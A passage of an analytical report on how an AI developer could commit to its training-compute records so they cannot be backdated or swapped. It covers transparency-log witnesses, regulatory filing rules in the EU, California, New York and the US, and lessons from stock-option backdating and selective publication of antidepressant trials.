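With c = 3, n = 10 and no dishonest witnesses, m must be at least 8. Valsorda gives the same number and says that a log with such a rule must periodically send its monitors at least eight signatures. One dishonest witness raises the minimum to 9, and two raise it to 10. With three, no value of m is high enough, because those three can sign the bank's tree by themselves.

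A monitor must also treat missing signatures as an alarm. If it expects eight and gets seven, the cause may be a power cut, but a split would look the same. The *Transparency Log Witness Protocol* does not specify how monitors should get the extra signatures. Some logs could collect them in the background, but others may be unable to, so monitors would need to contact the witnesses directly. Using one strict rule for everybody avoids this problem and is practical for a log of training records.

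### Old checkpoints

An operator can also hide an entry without splitting the log. Suppose Arden logs its second commitment on 20 March, and the operator keeps giving the regulator's monitor the checkpoint from 19 March. That checkpoint is real and has all its signatures. The bank gets a valid proof for the second commitment, while the monitor has counted only one. To be less conspicuous, the operator can occasionally give the monitor a newer checkpoint while still keeping it months behind.

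Sigsum (2021) described this attack in its design notes and observed that it leaves no misbehaviour to prove afterwards, because both checkpoints belong to the same tree and every witness followed the rules. Its remedy is a timestamp that witnesses check, so that a monitor can tell whether its checkpoint is current. This is one reason witness signatures now include the time.

The monitor has to check the signatures' timestamps, though, which is easy to forget. Valsorda's keyserver was first published without this check, and a later correction added it in 15 lines. The log must also request fresh signatures when nothing has changed, or the monitor couldn't tell an honest, inactive log from a dishonest one. The keyserver does so once a day, so a monitor could raise an alarm if the signatures are, say, two days old. A dishonest witness can put today's date on an old checkpoint, so the monitor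 needs as many fresh signatures as it would need to rule out a split.

The regulator can also protect itself in a dispute. Before relying on any proof, it can check whether the proof's checkpoint covers more entries than the last one its monitor read. If so, it can read the missing entries first.

### Counting organisations instead of machines

The formula assumes that witnesses are corrupted independently. By February 2025, TrustFabric had placed 15 ArmoredWitness devices with trusted custodians. These are small purpose-built computers, with open-source hardware and software, that a custodian plugs in and leaves running. The design makes it hard to steal a key or to put pressure on all the custodians at once.

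Transparency.dev acknowledges that TrustFabric is the "reputational unit" behind all 15 witnesses. For the purpose of trust, they therefore count as one witness. If that team turned dishonest, or someone took over its software updates, all 15 devices could be made to sign anything. A rule of 10 out of 15 would tolerate four dishonest witnesses only if the witnesses were independent. The custodians mainly protect against theft and local coercion.

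The same problem can be harder to see when the witnesses have different names. *Named policies for Sigsum* (Rudberg, 4 February 2026) presents the project's first ready-made policy for production use, with witnesses run by Glasklar Teknik, Mullvad and Tillitis. Rudberg acknowledges the policy's weakness, which is that all three companies have the same parent.

The keyserver's policy format can account for this by allowing groups within groups, so an operator with five machines can contribute one signature from any of them and still count once. Rudberg adds that the Sigsum project will never change a policy after releasing it and will publish stronger ones under new names. Arden and its regulator should likewise fix the list of witnesses in writing and keep it with the proof, because a company that is independent in 2026 may have a new owner by 2030.

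### Stolen and broken keys

A witness whose key has been stolen is as dangerous as a dishonest one, and the theft is harder to notice than the theft of a log's key. Transparency.dev's *Hardening Witnesses with Confidential Computing* explains that anyone can compare a log's signed statements with the log itself, but witnesses keep no history of what they signed. It describes a prototype on Google's cloud in which only one approved program can use the key, and special hardware attests that this program is running. Users would have to trust Google and the chipmaker AMD more, and the witness's operator less. The prototype is not ready for production.

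The signature method may be a more urgent problem. *Transparency Log Cosignatures* provides two, Ed25519 and ML-DSA-44, and recommends ML-DSA-44 for new witnesses because it should withstand quantum computers. Ed25519 relies on a 256-bit elliptic curve. If such curves are as weak as Valsorda infers from the NSA's advisory, an attacker could forge the signatures of every witness that uses Ed25519, and requiring more of those witnesses to sign would not help. All three witness keys in the keyserver's published policy use Ed25519.

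ML-DSA-44 signatures are 2,420 bytes each instead of 64. Eight of them take up about 19 kilobytes, which is negligible for a training record that someone may open once in ten years.

### Which witnesses are ready

The Witness Network, a shared project, keeps public lists of logs that need witnesses. An operator proposes an entry with the log's name, its key and a contact address, and participating witnesses then add the log automatically. Valsorda's keyserver got its three witnesses through the list for testing. Operators therefore no longer have to negotiate with each witness, which used to be the hard part of protecting a log against split views.

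Most of the witnesses that use these lists are not yet meant for serious use. In April 2026, Google had a testing witness and a staging witness, which is for rehearsal under realistic conditions, and was still preparing one for production. In late November 2026, IPng Networks, which also runs certificate logs, was still preparing its production witness too and had no launch date for it. It had tested its staging witness with 50,000 logs and 600 requests a second and promised to support it until December 2029. Geomys' *The Navigli Staging Witness* warns users to expect bugs because the witness runs the latest development version of its software.

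| Stage | Witnesses |
| --- | --- |
| Testing | Google's Little Garden, IPng's kladje |
| Staging | Google's Ring any bells?, IPng's krabbel, Geomys' Navigli |
| Production | Glasklar Teknik, Mullvad and Tillitis, in Sigsum's policy |
| In preparation | Google's and IPng's production witnesses |

The keyserver relies on Little Garden and Navigli, and Google says that nobody should rely on Little Garden for any purpose. A regulator could not find ten independent production witnesses among these today. It could recruit its own, for example from universities, auditors and other countries' regulators, since the software is free and running a witness takes little work.

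Rekor does not seem to require witness signatures yet. When version 2 became generally available in October 2025, Sigstore wrote that it would integrate witnesses "soon". Sigstore's later list of version 2's advantages, published by July 2026, did not include witnesses. Arden should therefore expect a Rekor proof to carry only the log's own signature.

A witness accepts a checkpoint from anyone, as long as the log's operator has signed it and the log is on the witness's list. The regulator could therefore download each new Rekor checkpoint, compute the consistency proof and collect the signatures itself, without waiting for Sigstore. It would have to get every yearly Rekor instance onto the witnesses' lists, and the bank would need to check its own proof against one of the countersigned checkpoints. Alternatively, Arden could use one of Sigsum's production logs, where the proof already includes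 witness signatures, and accept for now that the witnesses have a common owner.

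## Confidential filing with a regulator

Arden can also file its record, or a hash of it, with a public authority that must keep it secret. That single office records the date, keeps the copy and counts the versions, tasks that a log divides among its operator, monitors and witnesses. How well this works depends largely on the filing rules, which as of December 2026 differ widely between the European Union, California, New York and the US federal government.

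### A developer under the threshold files nothing

A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks after its model reaches 10^25 operations, or after it becomes known that the model will. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 52*, the notification must include the information needed to show this. Arden's record gives 9.2 × 10^24 operations, so Arden sends nothing. If Arden got under the threshold by leaving a stage of training out of its record, it also avoided the filing that would have committed it to that record in March. The Commission therefore receives dated records mainly from developers that admit to being over the threshold, who have much less reason to understate their compute.

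Estimates made before training help a little. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Obligations for GPAI Models Now Applicable* explains that developers should estimate their total compute before a large training run and notify the Commission if the estimate reaches the threshold. Arden should therefore have a pre-training estimate, and the Commission can ask for it. But nobody collects estimates below the threshold. The threshold could also change, since the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under AI Act* describes it as under review.

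Arden does have to write documentation. Every provider of a general-purpose model must draw it up, keep it current and give it to the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, on request. Free open-source models without systemic risk are exempt. Annex XI of the AI Act, in AGORA's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2024), requires at least the number of parameters, the training method, the origin and selection of the data, the compute used and the energy consumed. For models with systemic risk, the documentation must also describe how the developer evaluated them and tested them against attacks. Annex XI does not require a hash. The amendments of July 2026, in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), did not change the articles that impose these duties.

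Companies can sign a voluntary Code of Practice to show that they comply. Its standard form covers licensing, technical specifications, datasets, compute and energy use, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. One field is for evidence of the model's authenticity, such as a secure hash if the developer distributes the model's files. No other published rule comes closer to requesting a hash. But this hash identifies the finished model and doesn't commit Arden to a particular record of how it made the model. Since Arden keeps the model on its own servers, it could enter a web address instead.

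Signatories whose models exceed the threshold also send the AI Office a model report by the time they put the model on the market. The report describes the model, its risks, the tests and the safeguards. Neither the report nor the accompanying safety framework has to include a commitment to the training record. Zacherl maintains a searchable copy of the whole Code.

### From upload to acknowledgement

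If Arden had crossed the threshold and notified the European Commission, it would have had to use EU SEND, the Commission's platform for exchanging documents. The Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* lists what AI developers should submit there: notifications, requests for reassessment, reports of serious incidents, safety frameworks and model reports, and, from developers that have not signed the Code, an explanation of how they intend to comply. The list does not include voluntary deposits of training records by developers below the threshold.

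The Commission's competition department has used EU SEND since 2023. The European Commission's *EU SEND* describes encryption, two-factor login, traceability and checksums, which are short values computed from a file to detect changes in transit. The older system, described in the European Commission's *eTrustEx* (2019), added UNTRUSTED to the start of the name of any file that failed this check. It also made attachments unavailable in users' mailboxes after 12 weeks, though the Commission's archive may have kept them longer. EU SEND may keep attachments longer than the older system did, but Arden should not count on being able to download its own filing years later.

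The competition department accepts at most 4 gigabytes per transmission and 100 megabytes per file. It rejects zip files and doesn't count linked documents as part of the submission. If the AI Office has similar limits, Arden could send its compute accounts and list of datasets but not the full logs of a large training run. The rules don't prevent Arden from including a hash of each log, however, so it could commit to many terabytes of evidence with a one-page list.

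A filer under the EU's Digital Markets Act receives an upload notice and later an acknowledgement from a registry, according to the European Commission's *Questions and answers*. The procedure for AI developers under investigation is stricter. Under Article 14 of *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), a document must carry a qualified electronic signature, and it legally counts as received on the day the Commission sends its acknowledgement. If Arden uploads a file on Friday 6 March and the Commission acknowledges it on Monday, it counts as received on 9 March. A file doesn't count as received if it is unusable, contains malware or has a signature the Commission cannot verify. This regulation covers model evaluations and proceedings that may lead to a fine, so it may not apply to an ordinary notification.

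Article 14 does not mention a hash, but a digital signature is computed from the hash of the signed file, so signing a filing always involves hashing it. If an official changed the compute figure in Arden's filing, the signature would no longer match. Arden could not plausibly deny having signed the original. The signature does not protect against Arden and the official working together, because Arden can sign a second file and the official can replace the first with it.

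The acknowledgement is weaker evidence because the regulation does not require it to include the hash of the file received. On its own, it may show only that Arden sent something. If the Commission later lost the file, Arden could present a different signed file with the same acknowledgement.

### Corrections and deletion

The law requires Arden to keep its documentation up to date, so Arden has to change it. Signatories of the Code keep the documentation for at least ten years and give the AI Office the latest version on request. Under the Code's transparency chapter (European Commission, 2025), they must also protect the documentation from "unintended alterations", though the regulator in Arden's case would be more worried about deliberate ones.

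Arden keeps all the old versions until somebody asks for them. If the AI Office requests the documentation in November, Arden can rewrite the March version that week, update its list of changes to match and hand over both. For a developer under the threshold, the European rules are therefore no better against backdating than a list on the developer's own website, and in one respect they are worse, because outsiders can save copies of a website.

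Once Arden has filed something, corrections are easier to follow because the Commission already has the old version and the new one arrives with its own date. Updated model reports must also include a version number, a date and an explanation of the changes. If the Commission has designated a model as carrying systemic risk, its developer must wait at least six months before requesting a reassessment and must give new reasons.

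The Commission may not keep its copy forever. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 78*, on confidentiality, requires an authority to delete data once the purpose it collected the data for no longer calls for keeping it. The Commission has five years from an infringement to impose a fine. Each step in an investigation restarts this period, up to a limit of ten years plus any time the case spends in court. An infringement that ended in March 2026 could therefore lead to a fine until March 2031, or until March 2036 if the Commission kept investigating. The Commission can reasonably argue that it needs the file during this time, but it would be harder to justify keeping it for a lawsuit between Arden and the bank in 2037.

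If a company sells AI systems built on its own models, the July 2026 amendments also let the AI Office order it to retain all the data and documents needed to check compliance. The Office's inspectors can enter business premises in the EU, copy records and seal them. These powers cover the systems, not the underlying models, but a developer that sells both would often keep the records together. A retention order protects records only from the day it arrives, so it would not help with anything Arden had already rewritten.

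### California and New York

California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, about ten times Arden's declared total, and its main reporting duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

Even developers that the law covers do not file training records. The California Legislature's *SB 53* requires large developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of how they assessed catastrophic risks from using their models internally. These are due every three months unless the developer sets another reasonable schedule. Developers must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. PolicyRisk's *California SB 53* notes that if developers redact their published safety documents, they must keep the unredacted versions for five years.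 The developer keeps these versions itself, so a regulator that asks for one in the fourth year has only the redacted document to compare it with.

The summaries and incident reports are exempt from California's public-records law. The law governing these filings leaves it to the Office of Emergency Services to set up the reporting system. It does not require a hash, specify what receipt a filer gets, or set out how to correct an earlier summary. A developer could ask for a dated receipt, but the law doesn't entitle it to one.

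Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of New York's RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, and it will take effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The act creates an office within the state's Department of Financial Services. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* says the office will set up two reporting channels, one of them for critical safety incidents. Developers will have 72 hours to report an incident. They must also file a statement before developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state. Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act* lists the statement's contents as the company's identity, its contact details and, for privately held companies, its owners.

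With this statement, a regulator knows who owns the company and can more easily tell whether a subsidiary's filings belong with it, though the statement contains no information about training.

New York is also the most likely of these authorities to ask for hashes soon. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes the department's rulemaking power as broad. The department would still have to show that a hash falls within the purposes of the Act, but the request would be hard to call burdensome because a hash is only 64 characters long.

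### A federal framework that outsiders cannot read

In June 2026, the US government used an executive order to set up a voluntary framework for reviewing advanced models, which covers government access for up to 30 days before release. Officials went through the framework's text with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others on 4 August, and Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, reported that the White House would not publish it. In early November, The Information reported that the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework.

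Some details leaked. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports, citing people briefed on the meetings, that the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks. The framework does not clearly define "state of the art". Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, has sued four federal agencies for more information. According to TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued*, the group complains that the public does not know who takes part, how the government selects companies or what legal authority the reviews rest on. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* reports that officials also told the government's main AI testing centre to pause its public reports on models.

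Under the federal framework, outsiders cannot tell whether companies submit training records, whether the government hashes them, or how long it keeps them. Confidential filings are normally secret, but the rules governing them are public, so a bank could work out how much a filing proves without seeing it. Here the bank cannot read the rules, so it cannot work this out. A company that shares a record this way should keep its own proof of what it handed over and when.

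### What a filing offers that a log cannot

A false answer to a regulator can lead to a fine, whereas anyone can put the hash of a false record in a public log, usually without breaking the law. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) describes the powers the European Commission has had since 2 August 2026, which include the power to demand documents, obtain access to models and impose fines.

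| Rules | Maximum penalty |
| --- | --- |
| EU AI Act, providers of general-purpose models | €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher |
| California's SB 53 | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones, and $1,000 a day for failing to file a disclosure |

The 3% limit applies once a company's turnover passes €500 million. If Arden's turnover is €2 billion, the Commission can fine it up to €60 million, including for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers to a request. The New York figures come from AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments* (2026) and are a tenth of those in the original bill. The federal framework's own penalties, if it has any, are unknown, but US criminal law punishes knowingly false statements to federal agencies, even voluntary ones.

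A bare hash, however, contains no claim that could be false. If Arden files only a commitment, a penalty for false information cannot apply until Arden opens it. Arden should therefore have to file a signed statement with it, for example that the hash covers the complete record of all compute used for the model, including earlier stages. A named manager would have to sign the statement, which would be either true or false on the day of signing.

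The power to demand documents would also help if Arden claimed to have lost the salt needed to open its commitment. A log's operator cannot make Arden open the commitment, but the Commission can demand the record itself and fine a developer that fails to provide it. The Commission can also test the model and request access to its weights and source code, which may show that the record is wrong, for instance if the model has many more parameters than the record states.

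Finally, unlike a Rekor entry, a confidential filing does not reveal to rivals when Arden trained a model or how often it corrected the record. Secrecy is incomplete in Europe, where the Commission publishes a list of models with systemic risk, but the list does not include the filings or their hashes.

Oxford Law Blogs (2025) argues that Article 78 of the AI Act creates a structural imbalance in favour of secrecy, despite its proviso that confidentiality must not hinder enforcement, and proposes confidential access that regulators can enforce. This criticism seems fair if companies use secrecy to resist requests. But if Arden's rivals could easily get information from a regulator, that regulator would receive less complete records.

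### Backdating and swapping with inside help

Arden does not control the regulator's registry, so it could backdate a filing only with help from an official or an intruder with access to the system. One accomplice may be enough, as with a timestamp authority. But the official would risk a career and perhaps a criminal conviction, whereas an employee of a commercial timestamp service might only lose a job.

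Registration numbers make it harder for an official to backdate a filing. The Commission's main document register, Ares, gives each document a number and a date, and other people have letters with the neighbouring numbers. If the AI Office registers Arden's filing there, an official who wanted to add a March filing in November would need an unused number from March. But if Arden and the official planned ahead, Arden could file a harmless document in March, and the official could replace it in November with whatever record Arden needed by then. The swap wouldn't show in the number, which proves only that Arden filed something in March.

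Filing works much better against swapping. If Arden files two rival records for the same model, both reach the same office, and a competent official will ask why. The regulator doesn't need a monitor to search a log with millions of entries, because Arden's file contains only Arden's filings.

This protection does not extend to anyone else. The bank cannot see how many versions Arden has filed. Arden can show it a copy of the March record and a genuine acknowledgement, but the acknowledgement may not identify the record, and the duty of secrecy prevents the Commission from simply confirming the details. The bank has to trust the Commission's dates and copies although it cannot see them. With a log, the bank could have checked an inclusion proof in less than a second.

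Arden can see only part of its file. Once the Commission has sent preliminary findings that may lead to a fine, Arden can see the documents those findings mention. A few outside lawyers and experts, whom Arden names in advance, can normally see the rest under strict conditions. They might discover an altered filing at that stage, perhaps years after it was altered. Neither Arden nor these outsiders can see the Commission's internal documents, which probably include any internal record of who opened or replaced a file.

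### Two regulators, two records

A log can show two versions of a record only if its operator cooperates, but Arden can give two regulators different records without anyone's help. Suppose it sends the Commission the record with 9.2 × 10^24 operations to stay under the European threshold. It gives US officials who are testing the model the record with 1.1 × 10^25 operations, because it hopes to sell to the government and a larger training run sounds more impressive. Both authorities date their copies correctly and keep them unaltered, but neither learns that the other's is different unless they compare them.

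Inside the EU this is less of a risk, because the AI Office can also request documentation on behalf of national authorities. Article 78 leaves these authorities free to exchange information. An authority that receives information in confidence must consult the authority that supplied it before disclosing it further.

The Commission and the member states may share confidential information with a non-EU regulator only when necessary, and only if they have a confidentiality arrangement with its country that guarantees adequate protection. The provision permits sharing but does not require anyone to look for inconsistencies.

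California may share incident reports with the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or "appropriate" state agencies, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). Foreign regulators are not on the list, and the permission doesn't cover the summaries of risks from internal use. New York's office has yet to receive its first report. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) found it unclear whether the federal framework's "trusted partners", who get early access to models, could include foreign governments, and the EU declined to comment.

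Regulators could compare salted hashes without exchanging the records. A cautious lawyer might object that Article 78 protects all information obtained from a company, including hashes. Arden's consent would remove this obstacle. In merger cases, companies often sign waivers so that competition authorities in different countries can discuss their confidential documents. A waiver that covers only one hash per model would be much easier to agree to, and a developer that refused would attract attention.

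The comparison works only if Arden sends both regulators the same file. If the regulators use different forms, the documents and their hashes will differ even if Arden is honest. The simplest solution is for Arden to write one core record and attach an identical copy to each form. If a regulator wants to see only some of the fields, Arden can commit to each field separately, and the regulators can compare the hashes of the fields they both receive.

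### When the official copy disappears

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) lost almost eleven months of text messages from the phone of Gary Gensler, its chair until January 2025. The SEC Office of Inspector General (2025) traced the loss to a series of mistakes in the agency's technology office. FedScoop and the Washington Examiner's *SEC loses trove of Gary Gensler texts due to ‘avoidable’ errors* give the sequence:

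| Date | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 18 October 2022 | Last backup of the phone |
| 6 July 2023 | The phone loses contact with the SEC's management system but keeps working |
| 10 August 2023 | The technology office starts to wipe devices that have been out of contact for 45 days |
| 6 September 2023 | The system wipes Gensler's phone, and staff then reset it to its factory settings |

The reset erased the messages and the phone's system logs. The SEC recovered or recreated some of the messages from other sources, but it could not determine what the complete set had been.

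The lost records were messages on a phone, whereas the SEC keeps company filings in a separate system built for that purpose, so the case is weak evidence of how often regulators lose filings. But it shows that a large agency with strict legal duties and its own records office can lose important records without anyone being corrupt, because nobody had checked an automatic clean-up against those duties.

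This kind of accident would help a dishonest developer. If the regulator loses Arden's March filing, it will probably ask Arden for another copy, and Arden can supply a more favorable version. An agency that had kept a list of the filings' hashes elsewhere would notice the change. It could also count the missing files, which the SEC could not do with its lost messages.

The US federal courts had the opposite problem, because too many people gained access to their records. Their electronic filing system, CM/ECF, also holds sealed documents, which the public may not see. Bloomberg Government's *Russian Hackers Lurked in US Courts for Years, Took Sealed Files* reports that attackers had access to sealed records for years, and that it is unclear when they got in or when the courts noticed. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What to Make of the U.S. Federal Court Breach(es)* dates breaches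 of the system to at least 2020. The judiciary announced stronger protections in August 2025, and Infosecurity Magazine's *US Federal Judiciary Tightens Security Following Escalated Cyber-Attacks* quotes its description of the attacks as sophisticated and persistent.

By late September, more than 20 federal courts had issued new orders. According to Bloomberg Government's *Judiciary Restricts Access to Sealed Records After Cyber Hack* (2025), lawyers could still file sealed documents through the system, but nobody could view them there. Bloomberg Government's *Foreign Hackers Said to Access Sealed National Security Cases* reports that the Southern District of Florida had gone further in July by requiring sealed criminal documents to be filed on paper.

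For Arden, this is a reason to file a salted hash, which is useless to a thief, and hand over the full record only when the regulator needs it. The risk of filing full records grows with the number of developers that do so, because one break-in could expose all their training methods.

The press reports describe theft of documents, not alteration. But if courts cannot tell when the attackers got in, they may also struggle to show that nobody changed anything. Hashes stored on a separate system would let them check every document. The return to paper makes this harder, because a scan of a printed record has a different hash from the original file. The Commission also accepts registered mail and hand delivery when electronic transmission is impossible. In that case, Arden should put the hash on the first page and deliver the original file on a drive.

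### Audit logs and the duty to report losses

The usual safeguard against insider tampering is an audit log, which records who opened or changed a file. EU SEND's traceability is a similar safeguard for transmissions. Audit logs make it harder for a single clerk to replace Arden's filing unnoticed. They are less useful if the clerk's accomplice administers them, or if they are on the same machine as the records, as they were on Gensler's phone.

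When the Commission evaluates a model, it may require the developer to disable logging that would record the Commission's access. This is reasonable, because a developer that saw the tests could prepare for them. But then only the Commission has a full account of what it did, and Arden has to rely on that account if the two later disagree about the results.

US records law requires agencies to report lost records to the National Archives. The SEC (2025) reported a loss on 27 June 2025, almost 17 months after its records office learned of it on 2 February 2024. The SEC waited because the inspector general was investigating, and its practice is not to interfere with such investigations. In response to the inspector general's findings, the SEC turned off text messaging for most staff and started making more backups of senior officials' records.

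These duties probably make agencies more careful, and they make a loss harder to hide. But they apply only to losses that somebody notices, and a filing that an official has secretly replaced does not look lost. To show that a filing was replaced, Arden and the regulator need evidence kept outside the regulator's files. The cheapest kind is a signed receipt that states the date and the hash of each file. Arden would keep the receipt, so it would survive if the regulator's server were wiped, and Arden could no longer pass off a different file as the lost original. New York's office could require such receipts from the start, since it has no old filing system to replace.

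## Evidence from share-option dates and drug-trial results

No government has tried both public and private anchoring of AI training records and compared the results, so the best evidence comes from older kinds of records. In 2002 the United States cut the time executives had to report their share options from months to two business days, and researchers measured how much backdating fell. In medicine, researchers compared the trial results in the drug regulator's files with those in the articles doctors read.

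### How a low share price became the grant date

A share option lets an executive buy shares later at a fixed price, which companies usually set at the market price on the day of the grant. Suppose a board decides on 30 March to grant options on 100,000 shares. The shares trade at $30 that day but traded at $20 on 9 March. If the company backdates the grant to 9 March, the executive can buy shares worth $30 for $20 each, a paper gain of $1 million.

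The board could have offered the $20 price openly instead of hiding the discount with a false date. But under the accounting rules of the time, the company would have had to record the discount as an expense. It might also have lost a tax deduction, and shareholders disliked discounted options.

Heron and Lie (2007), in *Does backdating explain the stock price pattern around executive stock option grants?*, conclude that backdating explains most of a suspicious pattern in share prices around grants. They also describe cases that the SEC pursued. In one, the SEC alleged that an administrator at the software company Peregrine Systems looked back over the months between board meetings and chose the day with the lowest share price as the grant date. As a result, Peregrine understated its expenses by about $90 million. Heron and Lie also report that investigators found 49 backdated grants at Mercury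 Interactive, another software company.

The wider evidence began with *On the Timing of CEO Stock Option Awards* (2005), for which Lie collected 5,977 awards to chief executives from 1992 to 2002. Lie identified 1,668 that did not recur at the same time each year, which made their dates easier to manipulate. In the 30 trading days before these awards, the companies' shares returned about 3% less than a standard market model predicted. They then returned 2% more than predicted over the next ten days and almost another 2% more over the following twenty. For awards that did recur at the same time each year, returns were only about 1% below the prediction before the award and 1% above it afterward.

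Executives who knew that good news was coming could produce a similar pattern without falsifying the award date. Lie therefore looked separately at the part of each return that came from the market as a whole. It too was unusually low before the awards and unusually high afterwards. Executives can rarely predict when the whole market will turn, so this pattern suggests that some award dates were chosen later, by looking back at prices.

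Lie conceded that insiders might somehow be able to forecast the market and wrote that backdating would be "hard, if not impossible, to prove" in individual cases. A timestamp on each grant would have solved this problem.

### Two business days

Before 29 August 2002, executives often reported their option grants on an annual form, due 45 days after the end of the company's financial year. A grant made on the first day of the financial year could stay unreported for more than 13 months. The SEC's final rule (Federal Register, 2002) then moved these grants to a form due by the end of the second business day after the grant. The SEC published the reports a day after receiving them.

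Heron and Lie examined 3,735 unscheduled grants to chief executives from the first 27 months under the rule. To measure its effect, they compared the larger companies among these with similar companies in Lie's data from January 2000 onwards. They then divided all the grants made under the rule by how quickly the executives reported them. The table shows how far the shares' returns differed from the market model's prediction:

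| Grants | Number | 30 trading days up to the grant | 30 trading days after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Larger companies, before the rule | 1,647 | −5.61% | +3.67% |
| Larger companies, under the rule | 1,578 | −1.03% | +0.99% |
| Under the rule, reported within 1 trading day | 670 | −0.35% | +0.27% |
| Reported after 2 days | 1,857 | −1.18% | +1.85% |
| Reported after 3 days | 546 | −1.81% | +2.57% |
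| Reported after more than 3 days | 663 | −3.14% | +7.31% |

About 80% of the pattern disappeared at the larger companies. For grants that executives reported within a day, the remaining differences were too small to distinguish from chance. If executives had mainly been timing grants to precede good news, the pattern should not have depended on how quickly they reported the grants. About a fifth of the reports broke the two-day rule.

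The comparison has some weaknesses. The rule followed the collapse of Enron, when investors were watching executives more closely. Heron and Lie accept that this scrutiny may have contributed, but point out that it doesn't explain the difference between prompt and late reports. Executives also chose when to report, so those who reported promptly may simply have been more honest. At smaller companies, shares still beat the model by 3.85% in the 30 days after a grant, and the data contain no earlier figures for these companies, so we can't tell whether the rule had helped.

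Heron and Lie (2009), in *What Fraction of Stock Option Grants to Top Executives Have Been Backdated*, turned the price pattern into an estimate of how many grants companies had manipulated. They took 39,888 grants to top executives at 7,774 companies and compared each share's return in the 20 trading days after the grant with its return in the 20 days before. If nobody manipulated the dates, the later return should be lower about half the time. Suppose that companies manipulated a fraction p of the grants, and that the later return is always higher for these. The fraction q of grants with a lower later return is then

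q = (1 − p) / 2, so p = 1 − 2q

For unscheduled grants at the market price, the estimate was 23.0% before the rule and 10.0% under it. Under the rule, it was 7.0% for grants reported on time and 19.9% for those reported late. For grants reported within one day it was 0.3%, which suggests that manipulation other than backdating added little to the estimates. The share of reports filed on time also rose, from 66% in the last months of 2002 to 87% in 2005.

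### What carries over from options to training records

The options study is mainly evidence for prompt filing. Reports went to the SEC and became public under both the old and new rules, so the study doesn't compare public with confidential filing. An honest regulator that kept the reports confidential could have enforced the same two-day limit.

Arden should therefore have a short deadline for anchoring its commitment, wherever it does so. Two days may be stricter than necessary. With share options, every extra day gave a company another share price to choose from, whereas Arden gains most from waiting until it learns what the regulator will ask, which may take months. But a short deadline places almost no burden on Arden and makes lateness easy to notice, so a regulator with limited staff could begin with the developers that file late.

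The SEC had already brought its case against Peregrine, but public data also let outside researchers show how common the practice was. By March 2007, 257 companies had announced internal reviews or were under investigation.

Outsiders could not do the same with a list of hashes. Lie needed the grant dates and exercise prices, and a salted hash hides this kind of detail. Even a late commitment would be hard to recognise unless Arden also published the date training ended. A regulator that can open many developers' records could look for suspicious patterns, such as an unusual number of compute totals just below 10^25.

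### What the regulator knew about antidepressants

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires a company to register every trial it intends to use in an application to sell a drug. The company must specify its methods in advance and later submit the results, including the raw data. Journals publish only what researchers submit and editors accept.

Turner, Matthews and colleagues (2008), in *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy*, compared the two records for 12 antidepressants. They extracted the results of 74 studies with 12,564 patients from the FDA's reviews and then searched for the matching articles:

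| FDA's verdict | Published in agreement with the FDA | Published as positive against the FDA's verdict | Not published | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Positive | 37 | 0 | 1 | 38 |
| Questionable | 0 | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| Negative | 3 | 5 | 16 | 24 |
| Total | 40 | 11 | 23 | 74 |

In the articles, 48 of 51 studies (94%) appeared positive, compared with 38 of 74 (51%) in the FDA's files. The drugs' average effect was also 32% larger in the journals than in the FDA's data. In the 11 misleading articles, the researchers' planned main result was not statistically significant. Nine of the articles left it out, and the other two gave it less prominence than a more favourable result.

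Turner and colleagues could not tell whether the companies had failed to submit their negative studies or the journals had rejected them. Either way, the regulator held the fuller record, which made this a kind of split view.

Filing with the regulator let the FDA count the studies and check the results against the original plans, but it helped doctors much less. The FDA's reviews of the four newest drugs were on its website, but for the eight older ones Turner's team relied on paper copies that colleagues had obtained under the Freedom of Information Act. The bank would be worse off than the doctors if the law kept Arden's filing secret.

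Hashes would have solved part of this problem. Suppose the FDA had published a salted hash of each study's plan, under the drug's name, before the study began. Anyone could have counted 74 hashes and 51 articles and asked about the other 23 studies. Exposing the 11 misleading articles would also have required journals to make the companies disclose their plans, and someone to read them.

The FDA's file was also unusually complete because a company needed the agency's approval to sell its drug in the United States. A developer that stays under the EU's compute threshold has no such reason to file, so an AI regulator's records could have much larger gaps.

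### Did public registration help?

From 2005, leading medical journals required researchers to register trials publicly in advance, and a 2007 US law required many trials to be registered and their results reported. *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (Turner, Cipriani and colleagues, 2022) repeated the comparison for four antidepressants that the FDA approved between 2008 and 2013. Of the 30 trials, 15 were positive, and journals published all 15. Of the 15 negative trials, seven were published as negative, six were not published, and two were published only in a combined analysis with a positive result.

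The share of negative trials that journals reported accurately rose from 11% to 47%. (The 11% is 4 out of 37, a slightly different count from the one in 2008.) It is hard to say how much of the improvement came from registration. Turner and colleagues think the new policies played a major role, but mention that lawsuits and bad publicity might have brought about much of the change without them. The sample is also small, and five of the six unpublished trials concerned one drug, vilazodone. For the two newest drugs, they found no selective reporting.

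### Registered plans that changed anyway

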